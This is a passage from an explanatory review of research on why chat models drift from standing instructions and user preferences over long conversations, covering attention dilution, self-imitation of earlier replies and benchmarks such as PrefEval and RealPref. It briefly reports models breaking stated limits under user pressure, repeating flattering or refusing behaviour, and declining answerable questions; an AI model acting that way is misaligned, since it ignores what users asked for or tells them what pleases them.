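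Because 12 turns is short compared with SEQUOR's 50, Zhu and Yuan also ran a smaller check on longer conversations, with 72 replies at each point and without Gemini 3.1 Pro. The pass rate was 94.4% at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50. The drop from turn 12 to turn 50 is only three more failed replies, so it could easily be chance. It is also compatible with a real decline about as large as the one SEQUOR found for its best model with a single constraint. Good models of early 2026 probably drift slowly, if at all, when there is only one constraint.

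The user's requests during a conversation can affect compliance more than the number of turns does. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave models a research brief with fixed limits, such as a budget, and had them develop a proposal over six turns. In one condition, the user applied pressure with requests like "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". In another, the user only wrote "Continue." For two of the models, a model judge also scored the first five turns separately.

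In conversations where later requests pulled against the brief, 42% of the proposals from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stretched or broke a limit at turn 1. This rose to 79% at turn 2, when the first such request came, and to 87% by turn 5. GPT-5.4 faced the same requests and never exceeded 21%. When the user only wrote "Continue.", neither model's compliance dropped suddenly. Flash-Lite's jump at turn 2 differs from the slow fading in the character study. Bullet points that appear at turn 10 may also be caused by the tenth question rather than the length of the conversation. These results are only a first indication of the curve's shape, because they cover two models with 38 conversations per condition.

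Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue more generally that drift settles at a stable level. They measured how far a model's probabilities for the next token differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for good behavior. Their models were Llama 3.1 in two sizes and Qwen2 7B, all from 2024. In conversations of about ten turns, the difference moved up and down within a band and did not keep growing. To estimate where it settles, they fitted a line to the change from one turn to the next:

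Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b × Dₜ

Here Dₜ is the difference from GPT-4.1 at turn t. If b is negative, differences above −a/b tend to shrink and those below it tend to grow. For Llama 3.1 8B, this balance point was 20.4, or 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7.

This is weaker evidence for stable compliance than it first appears. Even if nothing pulled the model back toward the instruction, b would be negative if the difference varied at random around a fixed value, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. A small Llama model will also differ from GPT-4.1 in many ways unrelated to the user's instructions, and it could stay the same distance from GPT-4.1 while complying less and less. The result does count against the idea that errors must accumulate without limit, at least over ten turns.

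In *AttuneBench*, Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues (2026) had 11 models read 200 real conversations between people and chatbots, and predict how the people felt and which replies they preferred. The models did no worse on conversations of more than six turns than on shorter ones, which is another null result. But three of their scores fell over the course of a conversation. The largest drop was in accuracy on yes-or-no questions about the chatbot's behavior, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. Neither finding is much evidence about standing instructions, because the models had no instruction from the user to keep following.

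Training can prevent a steep decline in models that previously showed one. In *When Instructions Change*, Yang (2026) tested three Qwen3 models from 2025 on the first 30 turns of SEQUOR's Tuples regime, and their accuracy fell by 16 to 33 percentage points. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, started with the highest accuracy, 73.5%, and ended with the lowest, so size alone did not prevent the decline. After Yang trained the models to keep track of which instructions were in force, they lost only about 3 points over the same 30 turns. The models could already follow the constraints at the start of a conversation, and the training mainly improved how long they kept doing so.

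None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5 retains instructions strongly during runs lasting several days and is better at long work than Claude Opus 4.8. This is the company's description of its own product, and it concerns work toward a goal, where many of the instructions define the task and the model has to return to them to make progress. A model doesn't need to return to a ban on bullet points to help someone plant a garden, so it could retain task instructions for days and still lose a ban like this within an hour.

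## Why an early instruction loses influence as the text grows

The usual explanation for instruction drift is attention dilution, in which a fixed piece of text receives a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. The share shrinks partly because the instruction stays the same length while the conversation gets longer, but it also depends on what the model has learned to attend to.

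### The instruction's share of attention

A chat model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which weigh the context independently of one another. When a head works on the newest token, it gives every token j in the context a score sⱼ and turns the scores into weights:

sⱼ = (q · kⱼ) / √d

wⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here n is the number of tokens in the context, q is a list of d numbers that the head computes from the newest token, and kⱼ is a similar list for token j. The product q · kⱼ is large when the two lists match well. The instruction's share of attention is the sum of the weights on its tokens.

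If all the attention scores are equal, each of the n tokens in the context gets a weight of 1/n. A 200-token instruction then gets 20% of the attention in a 1,000-token context and 2% in a 10,000-token one.

Real attention heads can give an instruction a larger share than this by scoring its tokens higher. To keep a 20% share at 10,000 tokens, each instruction token needs about 12 times the weight of an ordinary token, which takes a score only 2.5 points higher. At a million tokens, the score has to be 7.1 points higher. Since weights grow exponentially with scores, a model could in principle learn to keep attending to an instruction through any conversation of practical length.

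### Li and colleagues' measurement on Llama 2

Li and colleagues tracked this share in one attention head of Llama 2 7B, a smaller relative of the 70B model in which they had found drift. In 12 conversations, they recorded how much attention the head gave the system prompt while the model wrote each reply. The share stayed nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply between replies. If the head had spread its attention evenly over all tokens, the share would have shrunk with every new token, no matter who wrote it.

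Li and colleagues explain this pattern geometrically. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. Earlier research had found that these arrows tend to point in similar directions, forming a narrow cone. An attention head mixes the arrows of earlier tokens using positive weights, so the result stays inside the cone. The model's own words therefore add few new directions, which would explain the flat stretches. The user's words can point elsewhere, and they widen the cone until the system prompt's directions make up only a small part of it.

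Their estimate of how fast this happens is:

(size of the original cone) / (size of the widened cone) ≲ ε^(d₂ − d₁)

The original cone spans d₁ dimensions and the widened one spans d₂. The small number ε is how far an arrow may stray from the cone and still count as part of it. If ε is 0.1, two extra dimensions shrink the ratio to something on the order of one-hundredth.

The proof depends on strong simplifications. It leaves out the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time, and it treats the model's final arrow as the next token, with no choice among words. It also assumes that each head's transformations keep arrows inside the original cone. A further result shows that completely random user tokens would eventually fill the whole space, but for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama 2 70B, the guarantee requires over 32,000 such tokens, while the model's context window holds 4,096.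 The ratio compares the sizes of two cones and doesn't measure where the tokens lie inside them, so it is only an analogy for the attention share.

A later measurement fits the cone account poorly. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied models that work through games and other tasks step by step. As the context grew, attention to the system prompt fell and attention to the model's own earlier replies rose, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. Under that account, we would expect the user's text to draw attention away from the system prompt, but here the model's own replies did. However, the user's messages were feedback from the task, which may be more uniform than what people write.

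Li and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation between drift and falling attention to the system prompt. They also compared Llama 2 7B with its chat version, which was trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of its attention, but that share still fell over the conversation.

### Two prompts followed by the same text

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) measured how an early text affects the model's internal state, rather than how much attention the text receives. The title refers to black holes, which keep almost no trace of the matter that formed them.

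The method starts with two short prompts that differ in a known way. In one pair, it is raining in Paris in the first prompt and snowing in the second. Xiang follows both with the same Wikipedia passage, runs the model on each version, and compares the model's internal state (the list of numbers a layer holds for a token) at the same point in the passage. Because the passage is identical, any difference between the two states must come from the prompt. If the model wrote its own continuations, the two texts would diverge, which would also make the states differ.

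Xiang repeated this with eight passages per pair and kept the part of the difference that all eight had in common. The pairs included sentences with one word changed, paraphrases, English sentences with their French translations, and unrelated sentences. In each case, the difference shrank approximately as a power of the distance t from the prompt:

difference ∝ t^(−α)

A larger exponent α means faster forgetting. If attention were uniform, a prompt's share of it would shrink with an exponent of 1. Training makes models forget their prompts faster. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, compared with about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models, which have the same structure but random weights.

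| Case | Exponent | Shrinkage when the distance grows 64-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | 0.2 to 0.5 | 2 to 8 times |
| Trained models | 0.55 to 0.7 | 10 to 18 times |
| Share of uniform attention | 1 | 64 times |

With an exponent of 0.6, in the middle of the trained range, the difference becomes about twelve times smaller when the number of tokens after the prompt grows 64-fold. Most of the experiments covered an increase of that size, from 16 tokens to 1,024.

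A bigger change between prompts leaves a bigger trace at the start, but the trace fades at almost the same rate. In the last layer Xiang reports for Pythia-160m, a small open model, the exponent was 0.69 for a single changed word and 0.70 for two unrelated sentences.

The chance of a lapse depends on the model's habits as well as the size of the instruction's trace, so a twelvefold smaller trace doesn't make lapses twelve times as likely. Suppose that "never use bullet points" lowers the log-odds of starting a list by 6 at first and by only 0.5 later. If a question would otherwise produce a list half the time, the chance of a list rises from 0.25% to 38%. If it would otherwise produce one 5% of the time, the chance rises only to about 3%. Lapses would then appear mainly where the model's habits strongly favor what the instruction forbids, as with the sowing calendar in the garden conversation.

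### Direct and relayed influence

Information from a prompt can reach a later token in two ways. On the direct path, an attention head at the later token attends to the prompt itself. On the relayed path, it attends to a token in between that has already taken in information from the prompt. The first layer has only the direct path, because the tokens in between have not yet taken in any of that information.

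The direct path weakens as the context grows, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the tokens an attention head can draw on. The relayed path can last longer, because every new token may pass the information on. In every reported layer of untrained Pythia-160m beyond the first, relaying accounted for 73% to 97% of the difference remaining at the end of the passage. The relayed part barely faded, which is why the prompt's influence fades slowly in untrained models.

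Training weakens this relay early on. Xiang measured the same pairs at eight stages of Pythia-160m's training and found that faster forgetting began between steps 128 and 512 of 143,000. The exponent in the last layer reported rose from 0.41 to 0.68 over those steps. In the finished model, the relayed part was roughly half of the remaining difference beyond the first layer, but the two parts partly cancelled each other, so their sum is more reliable than either part.

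Training a model to predict the next word may reward forgetting. Remembering that it is raining in Paris does little to help a model predict an unrelated Wikipedia passage. When Xiang shuffled the passage's sentences, the exponent for a changed word in the last layer of Pythia-1b, a larger version of the model, fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Coherent text may give the model something more useful to attend to, though Xiang has not tested this. A standing instruction is relevant to every reply, so these experiments may overstate how quickly it loses influence in a chat model.

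### What happens when dilution is cancelled

To test whether dilution causes the forgetting, Xiang cancelled it by adding a bonus to the score of each prompt token:

bonus = log(number of tokens in the context / number of tokens in the prompt)

Because attention weights depend on the exponential of the score, the bonus multiplies each prompt token's weight by the ratio in parentheses. The head then rescales the weights to add up to one. If attention is otherwise uniform, the 200-token instruction above gets a 56% share at 1,000 tokens and 51% at 10,000, compared with 20% and 2% without the bonus.

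Forgetting nearly stopped in the untrained model, where the last layer's exponent fell from 0.35 to 0.06. In the trained model, the exponent fell from 0.65 to 0.25. A stronger version, with a separate bonus for each head, lowered it to about zero. As a control, Xiang gave the same bonus to an equally long stretch at the start of the Wikipedia passage. That lowered the trained model's exponent only to 0.53, so most of the drop came from extra attention to the prompt itself.

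Xiang concludes that forgetting in these models requires dilution. The evidence is strong for the untrained model, where a correction calculated from context length alone was almost enough to preserve the prompt's influence. It is weaker for the trained model, because a large enough boost to attention on the prompt would preserve its influence whatever had been reducing it. The boosts also damaged the trained model. The simple bonus raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 16%, and the separate bonuses raised it by at least 140%. Li and colleagues' split-softmax also boosts attention to the system prompt, but as a way to improve compliance.

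Several other limits affect how much these results say about chat products:

- The models have between 160 million and 1.5 billion parameters, far fewer than the models people chat with. Those in the forgetting experiments had no training to follow instructions.
- The measurements end at 2,048 tokens or earlier, which a few long replies would exceed. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, forgetting slowed noticeably over the last doubling of length, so the power law may not continue.
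- People wrote the continuations. In a small preliminary test, text written by the model gave similar exponents.

Xiang's theorem proves that for most current designs, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink at least about as fast as 1/t, apart from logarithmic factors. When this bound takes effect depends on how unequal the attention scores are. In early layers of the trained Pythia-160m, the gap between the highest and lowest score was typically 17 to 18 points, so one token could have over ten million times the weight of another. For a prompt of about 28 tokens, the bound then doesn't apply until the text is hundreds of millions of tokens long. Gaps this large also leave ample room for the 7.1-point advantage that would protect a 200-token instruction at a million tokens, so forgetting is not mathematically inevitable for these models at ordinary lengths.

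### Does less attention cause drift?

The attention a text receives is a poor guide to its influence. In Pythia-160m, attention to the prompt predicted the rate of forgetting only for a short period early in training. Before that period, it did not account for influence relayed through other tokens. Afterward, much of the attention went to sinks, tokens such as the first one in the context that receive large attention weights but carry no information specific to the prompt.

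This is a problem for Li and colleagues' measurement, because a system prompt usually comes first and their sum includes the first token. Some of the share of attention they plotted may have gone to a sink and had nothing to do with the instruction. Wan and colleagues counted the first three tokens separately and still found that attention to the system prompt fell.

A small experiment in *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly compared how much attention text received with how it affected the model's behavior. It tested five kinds of text inserted into the model's context. The text that received the most attention had no effect on what the model did, and the only text that had an effect received less attention. The comparison covers 36 matched cases and attention in one layer, so it shows that text can receive more attention without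 having more effect on behavior, but not how often this happens.

Canaverde and colleagues found that a new constraint restored accuracy to its first-turn level even at turn 41, which simple dilution also fails to explain. If attention were uniform, an instruction's share of it would depend on the instruction's length and the length of the context, but not on position, so a constraint given at turn 41 should do no better than an equally long one from turn 1. Attention would have to favor recent text to produce this result, and the first layer of Pythia-160m did develop such a preference during training. Gradual dilution also doesn't explain the sudden rise in violations that Kruthof saw at turn 2, when the model could still state the limits it was breaking.

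Repeating an instruction just before the reply often seems not to be enough, which suggests that distance is only part of the problem. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, as they played students with ADHD in 28-turn conversations. Inserting the full character description again just before a reply reduced drift by 35–38%, while inserting a short instruction about the particular behavior that had slipped reduced it by 87%. Both kinds of insertion lasted for only one reply, which limited what either could achieve. The short instruction also added information about what had gone wrong, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of attention.

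*DIAL* (2026) tested a method that should avoid dilution because it doesn't depend on attention to an instruction in the context. It adjusts the model's internal state at every token to push replies toward a chosen concept. The effect still weakened over ten-turn conversations. The method's developers had trained it only on single replies, and the weakening was smaller after they put unrelated earlier turns before half the training requests. Some drift therefore seems to come from a lack of training on long conversations. But after the same extra training, a related version that received its instruction as text, in the first turn only, lost the concept from turn 2 onward.

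*Rhea* (2025) treats dilution as one of three interacting problems, along with early errors that spread through the conversation and a shift of focus from general instructions to whatever is locally relevant. In its example, a model told to begin every reply with the letter "o" does so once, then fails on the next two turns. Dilution alone is unlikely to explain a failure after so short an exchange.

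### What the model's own replies carry forward

An instruction can keep affecting a model's replies after its direct influence fades, if its effects are visible in the earlier replies. Xiang let models continue freely from different prompts, then trained a simple classifier to identify the prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, the classifier still identified the prompt's language with an accuracy of 81% for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing would give 50%. It could no longer detect a changed detail, a paraphrase or a change of genre. When Xiang supplied the continuation instead, the trace of the prompt's language inside the model faded about as fast as that of a single word.

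The language persisted because of the text itself. A French prompt makes the first words French, and each later word follows text that is already French. This doesn't always keep the language stable, since between 4 and 11 of every 32 Qwen continuations changed language. The test covered only three scenes, and the classifier counted words without regard to their order, so it may have missed subtler traces of genre.

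A model can follow some standing instructions by continuing the pattern of its earlier replies. After "Always reply in French", those replies are in French, and after "Never use bullet points", they are in paragraphs. But "I am vegetarian" doesn't affect replies about train tickets or tax forms, so when the conversation turns to dinner, the model has to rely on the original statement.

The same process can preserve a lapse. Wan and colleagues found that when a model writes a reply, each token attends more strongly to tokens at about the same position in earlier replies. A model that opened its last answer with a bulleted list would give extra weight to that opening when it starts the next one. When they periodically cleared all but the latest round of the history, Qwen3-8B's average score over eight tasks rose to 68.9, from 54.4 with the full history. The tasks measured success at games and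 similar problems, not instruction-following. Clearing the history also shortens the context, so the gain could come from less imitation, less dilution, or both.

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes models copying from their own earlier replies in real conversations. In one, a user asked for code using one method of analysis and later told the model to switch to another. With its earlier answer in the context, the model carried over a setting that belonged to the first method, but without that answer it wrote correct code. The paper also reports that stylistic habits spread in the same way. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often maintained or improved quality, so much of the text that dilutes an early instruction may be unnecessary.

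One test suggests that the content of earlier replies can matter more than their length. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied Llama 2) used conversations in which the user revealed a task bit by bit. The researchers replaced every model reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged" and had the model write the last one again. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by an average of 0.027 over 2,973 conversations with five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna. In a smaller sample, they also repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. Scores rose by 0.068 with the long replacements and 0.069 with the short ones.

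If dilution had been hurting these models' performance, the short replacements should have helped more. But a long row of identical words may be easier for a model to ignore than ordinary text, and the conversations were not tests of standing instructions. The average effect was also small, but some conversations showed large effects. Of 237 conversations in which splitting up the task had hurt the result, 63.7% contained at least one earlier reply whose replacement alone improved the final score, although most single replacements changed nothing.

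Models seem to imitate their earlier replies, even flawed ones. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that final answers stuck closely to the preceding reply, and equally so whether that reply was sound or flawed. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) held the question constant, varied what came before it, and found that Llama 3.1 tended to repeat its earlier behavior. The tendency was much stronger for refusing or flattering the user than for making up facts.

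In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a violation in the first reply predicted further violations in the next three replies. This is weaker evidence of imitation, because a topic that leads to one violation may lead to another even if the first isn't in the model's context.

Lapses don't always persist. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), when a user asked the model to double-check its answer, answers that had followed the rules still did so 80–100% of the time, and answers that had broken them often improved. One model, GLM, did the reverse. However, these users prompted a second look, whereas an ordinary user may continue the conversation without mentioning a stray list.

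A model's imitation of its own earlier replies could alone produce a decline in compliance that looks like dilution. Suppose a model complies 98% of the time on the first reply and after any compliant reply, but only 10% after a lapse. Compliance then falls to 88% by the tenth reply and levels off at 83%, although the instruction's direct influence never changes. Dongre and colleagues reported drift that levels off in a similar way. Dilution alone would keep moving compliance toward the model's rate without the instruction.

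## Recalling a preference without applying it

Suppose a user tells a chat model "I don't like jazz" and later asks it what to do in New Orleans, a city full of jazz clubs. If the user had asked "What music do I dislike?", the model would only need to find the earlier statement. The question about New Orleans doesn't mention music, so the model also has to identify the statement as relevant and leave out some of its usual suggestions. If the model can name the dislike when asked but still recommends a jazz club, it has failed to apply a preference it can retrieve.

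The jazz example comes from *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the PrefEval benchmark to test whether models use preferences unprompted. Its models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but a simple experiment in the paper helps distinguish the two failures.

### How PrefEval works

PrefEval has 1,000 pairs of a user preference and a later question that invites an answer that violates it. For example, a user with a severe peanut allergy asks for authentic Thai restaurants, and a user who never wears floral patterns asks about spring dresses. The researchers used Claude 3 Sonnet to generate about 10,000 candidate pairs on 20 everyday topics, then filtered them by hand and with the help of models. They favored pairs in which models often violated the preference when they had not seen it.

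Each preference comes in three forms:

- **Explicit:** the user states it in one sentence.
- **Implied by a choice:** the model suggests four options, and the user's choice among them reveals the preference.
- **Mentioned in passing:** the user brings it up during four to eight turns about something else. In one case, a school librarian planning a bookstore trip mentions needing gluten-free snacks.

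PrefEval inserts up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated chat between the preference and the question. This chat comes from real conversations that many other people had with 25 different models, so it isn't obvious that the person asking the question is the one who stated the preference. This may make PrefEval harder than an equally long conversation with one user.

A model judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, answered four yes-or-no questions about each reply, and the answers determined the type of error:

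| Error type | What the reply does |
|---|---|
| Unaware | Breaks the preference without mentioning any preference |
| Hallucinated | Breaks the preference while attributing a different one to the user |
| Inconsistent | States the preference correctly but breaks it |
| Unhelpful | Doesn't break the preference, but gives no useful answer |

A reply with none of these errors counts as correct. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found 5% of them wrong.

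### What a reminder changes

Without any help, accuracy on explicit preferences fell from about 80% to below 30% within five turns. At ten turns, six of the models averaged between 10% and 17% across the 20 topics. According to the abstract, most models fell below 10%, but only one of these six did, and only just. This is a much steeper fall than SEQUOR found over 50 turns, probably in part because PrefEval favors questions on which the model's habits conflict with the preference.

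The researchers then added a reminder after the question, asking the model to consider the earlier discussion and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". The reminder doesn't include the preference itself, so if it restores compliance, the model must have been able to find the preference in the context.

To compare the strongest models, they used only the questions about restaurants:

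| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

Other scores imply that this topic has about 56 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but a rise from 7% to 91% is far too large to be chance. At ten turns, or about 3,000 tokens, Gemini 1.5 Pro could usually find the preference but rarely used it unless reminded. At 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder no longer helped Gemini 1.5 Pro or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as we would expect if they could no longer find the preference. It still helped o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. That model could find the preference in nearly every case at either length, and without the reminder it failed mostly because nothing prompted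 it to retrieve the preference.

These results suggest that failing to apply a preference is the main problem early in a conversation, and that failing to retrieve it can become the main problem later. The change is more gradual in two older models, which the researchers tested on all 20 topics. The table also includes a method that finds the five exchanges in the conversation most similar to the question and repeats them next to it, with a request to respect any relevant preferences.

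| Model and method | 10 turns | 70 turns | 300 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, no help | 13% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, reminder | 99% | 87% | 55% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, search | 92% | 78% | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, no help | 16% | 9% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, reminder | 92% | 48% | 32% |
| Claude 3 Haiku, search | 85% | 63% | 51% |

The reminder eliminated about 99% of Claude 3 Sonnet's failures at ten turns, 86% at 70 turns and 51% at 300 turns. For Claude 3 Haiku, a smaller model, it eliminated 90%, 43% and 26%. Repeating the relevant text helped less than the reminder at ten turns for both models, but it helped more at 300 turns, by 15 points for Sonnet and 20 for Haiku. This is the result we would expect in long conversations if the failures that remained after the reminder were mostly failures to retrieve the text.

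The search can also miss the preference. It looks for text that resembles the question, and "I don't like jazz" doesn't closely resemble a question about a trip to New Orleans. For Claude 3 Sonnet at 300 turns, accuracy with the search was 88% on questions about hotels but 26% on questions about diet.

The reminder results give only a minimum for how often a model could retrieve the preference, because a model may fail with the reminder and still be able to find the preference. With the reminder, Llama 3 70B reached only 46% at ten turns, while the much smaller Llama 3 8B reached 85%. But when the researchers had the 70B model write an answer, check it against any earlier preferences and revise it, accuracy rose to 87%. Neither this procedure nor the reminder reveals the preference, so the model must have been able to find it in many of the cases where the reminder had failed. Lost text is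 also an unlikely explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 45% at ten turns, since the older Claude 3 Sonnet scored 96% on the same restaurant questions.

### What the error types add

Without a reminder, most errors at ten turns were of the "unaware" type. This label implies that the model lost the preference, but the judge can't tell that from the reply. A list of jazz clubs that doesn't mention the user's taste looks the same whether the model lost the preference or didn't use it. The reminder's large effect at ten turns suggests that the model still had the preference but didn't use it.

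The errors that remain after a reminder are more informative. A model that can't find a preference may invent one or reply that it has no record of any. Hallucinated and unhelpful replies both became noticeably more common as conversations grew longer, which supports the idea that retrieval fails later in a conversation. The search also reduced hallucinated preferences.

Unhelpful replies are less clear evidence of a retrieval failure, because some of them may come from a trained habit. The Claude models declined to answer more often than the Mistral models, especially in long conversations. A model that has learned to say it can't see past conversations might say so when the reminder mentions "our earlier discussion", even if that discussion is in its context.

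Inconsistent replies are the most direct evidence of recall without application, because they state the preference correctly and then go against it. They appeared when the researchers used reminders and other aids. PrefEval may undercount them because its judge's instructions define a violation as a conflicting suggestion with "no acknowledgment of the user's preference at all". Taken literally, this excludes any reply that names the preference, although the judge evidently didn't always apply it that strictly.

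### Repeating an instruction and then breaking it

*Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (Han, 2025) measured recall and compliance separately. The test has about 1,100 conversations covering nine kinds of task, most of which require the model to combine several earlier messages. Fixed rules score the replies, so the results don't depend on a model judge.

In one task, the model must repeat an earlier instruction, such as the third one. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, reproduced the instruction exactly in 61% of cases. Its average BLEU score, which measures the overlap in word sequences and is 1 for an exact match, was 0.82. But on five of the nine tasks, GPT-4o's scores fell as the conversation grew longer. Han concludes that the model can retrieve the instructions but has trouble tracking and following them.

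The privacy task best supports this conclusion. The user asks the model not to mention something, such as a credit card number or a health condition, and later makes a request that invites the model to reveal it. GPT models were good at repeating instructions but less effective at keeping such secrets. In another task, the user states dietary restrictions and later asks, for example, for the recipe with the fewest calories from a list. The model must skip any recipe that breaks the restrictions, even if it has the fewest calories.

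For several other tasks, such as tracking changing product prices or calculating terms of a number sequence, a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model ignored an instruction. The model may get these wrong while trying to do exactly what the user asked. Han also compares overall scores without checking whether a model could repeat the instruction it had just broken. Kruthof's study of research proposals came closer to testing this, since its models could still state the limits that their proposals exceeded.

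Han looked at attention in two failures by Llama 3.2. In the privacy example, most of the model's attention went to the latest message and little to the request for secrecy. These are single cases, and attention may be an unreliable guide here too. In four example pairs from PrefEval, Mistral 7B's attention to explicit and implied preferences did not obviously differ, even though models generally followed the implied ones less often.

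The newest direct comparison is *Know It, Act on It* (2026), which tested 16 systems on 1,000 preferences. Some systems had a separate memory, and others read the whole history. The systems often did well on questions about what the user preferred but poorly when they had to act on those preferences. The gap varied with the type of preference, and health and emotional topics were especially hard. The study attributes the errors to failures of retrieval, comprehension and application, and comprehension failures were the most common. A model may therefore have the right text available but misunderstand what it means for the request, which dividing errors into only retrieval and application overlooks.

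*Know It, Act on It* gave each preference a single relevant passage with few distractions, and it predicts a wider gap between recalling and applying preferences in real use, where histories are messier. The gap may not widen, though, because a messier history would also make it harder to answer questions about the preference. If both scores fall, the gap could stay the same or shrink.

### Newer models in longer contexts

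Guo and colleagues' RealPref gives each invented user a life history and a series of conversations, and adds random exchanges to control the length. On open questions, the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini fell significantly as the context grew from 2,000 tokens to 37,000, 72,000 and 142,000.

The researchers also kept the total at 142,000 tokens and moved most of the random exchanges to the end, which put more text between the preferences and the question. Both GPT-5 models' scores fell again, so for them the distance between a preference and the question matters as well as the total length. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 2026 model, also scored lower as the context grew, but moving the exchanges had no clear effect on its score.

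None of the changes in length had a consistently significant effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Guo and colleagues suggest that the weaker models rarely used the preferences at all, which would leave little room for a decline.

Reminders and search followed the same pattern as in PrefEval. At 142,000 tokens, a reminder helped the GPT-5 models about as much as a search that repeated relevant exchanges, but at 247,000 tokens the search helped more. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, the search already helped more than a reminder at 142,000 tokens. For Claude 3 Haiku in PrefEval, it did so by 23,000 tokens, although the two tests use different preferences and questions. Stronger models can evidently retrieve a preference from further back, but even GPT-5 needed a reminder to make full use of it.

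### Preferences that the user only hints at

RealPref expresses each preference in four ways. The user may state it directly, mention it during a conversation about something else, or hint at it, for instance by saying that the thought of a treadmill "puts me to sleep". In the least direct version, the user reveals it over several conversations, such as by considering joining a gym and then describing how much more enjoyable a dance event was.

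Both GPT-5 models scored lower as the wording became less direct, though their scores for the two least direct wordings did not differ significantly. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored higher with a direct statement than with any other wording, but their scores did not differ reliably among the other wordings. Wording had no consistent effect on Llama 3.3 70B or Qwen3-235B, perhaps because they seldom used the preferences in any form.

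When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite read only the relevant conversations, it answered 95% of true-or-false questions correctly, even with the least direct version of the hints. On a subset of the questions, with the same kind of evidence spread through a 37,000-token context, GPT-5 mini, a stronger model, got 81.5% right and DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 67.9%. Guessing would give 50%. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to lie in finding the hints among other text and combining them.

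A memory system can help by interpreting hints in advance and storing them as explicit notes. A small experiment at 142,000 tokens compared search with Mem0, a system that extracts and summarizes information from past conversations. When the preference was stated directly, Qwen3-235B scored about 4.5 out of 5 for awareness of it with either method. With the least direct wording, it scored 3.7 with search and 4.3 with Mem0. However, GPT-5 mini wrote Mem0's notes, so some of the improvement may come from a stronger model interpreting the hints.

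### Preferences that the model has to generalize

Each RealPref user also has three preferences that never appear in the history, which the model should infer from the user's other preferences. In one example, the model should infer that a user who likes street food, quirky hotels and unconventional makeup prefers independent films to formulaic blockbusters.

Models did worse on these inferred preferences than on preferences the user had expressed. A reminder helped all of them. With it, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3 70B even did better on inferred preferences than they had on expressed ones without it. For these three models, failing to consider the user's preferences at all was evidently a bigger problem than the difficulty of generalizing. The GPT-5 models used preferences more often without a reminder, and inferred preferences remained harder for them even with one.

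A low score here sometimes reflects reasonable caution. The benchmark's rules allow inferences only between closely related areas, yet the film example relies on tastes in food, hotels and makeup. A cautious model might recommend a mix of films or ask the user what she likes, and many users would find that more reasonable than a confident guess.

### Invented users and real ones

None of these tests measures how often models fail to use real users' preferences. PrefEval and RealPref use questions chosen so that a generic answer would probably be wrong, and most everyday requests are not like that. A vegetarian who asks for a fruit salad recipe will get a suitable answer even if the model has lost the preference.

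The distances PrefEval tests are also unusual for a single conversation. According to Guo and colleagues, the real conversations in WildChat average about 2.5 turns, and only 3.7% have more than ten. PrefEval's 300-turn results are more relevant to products that feed past conversations back to the model. But those products usually select or summarize the old text, while PrefEval by default gives the model all of it.

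Invented users also have unusually stable preferences. A real user who dislikes jazz might still want to hear it on a trip to New Orleans, and could say so after seeing the first reply, but these tests end with that reply. The tests count every failure equally, so recommending a restaurant that cooks with peanuts to someone with a severe peanut allergy lowers the score as much as recommending a floral dress to someone who dislikes floral patterns.

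Finally, a model can take more account of a user without producing replies that people like better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators compared replies written with and without access to personal memories. They preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without it in 41.9%, and judged the rest about equal. The result varied with the model that wrote the replies and covers personal memories in general, not only stated preferences. PrefEval can't detect whether people like one reply better than another, because its judge checks only whether a reply is helpful and respects the user's preference.

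## Many instructions at once, and instructions that change

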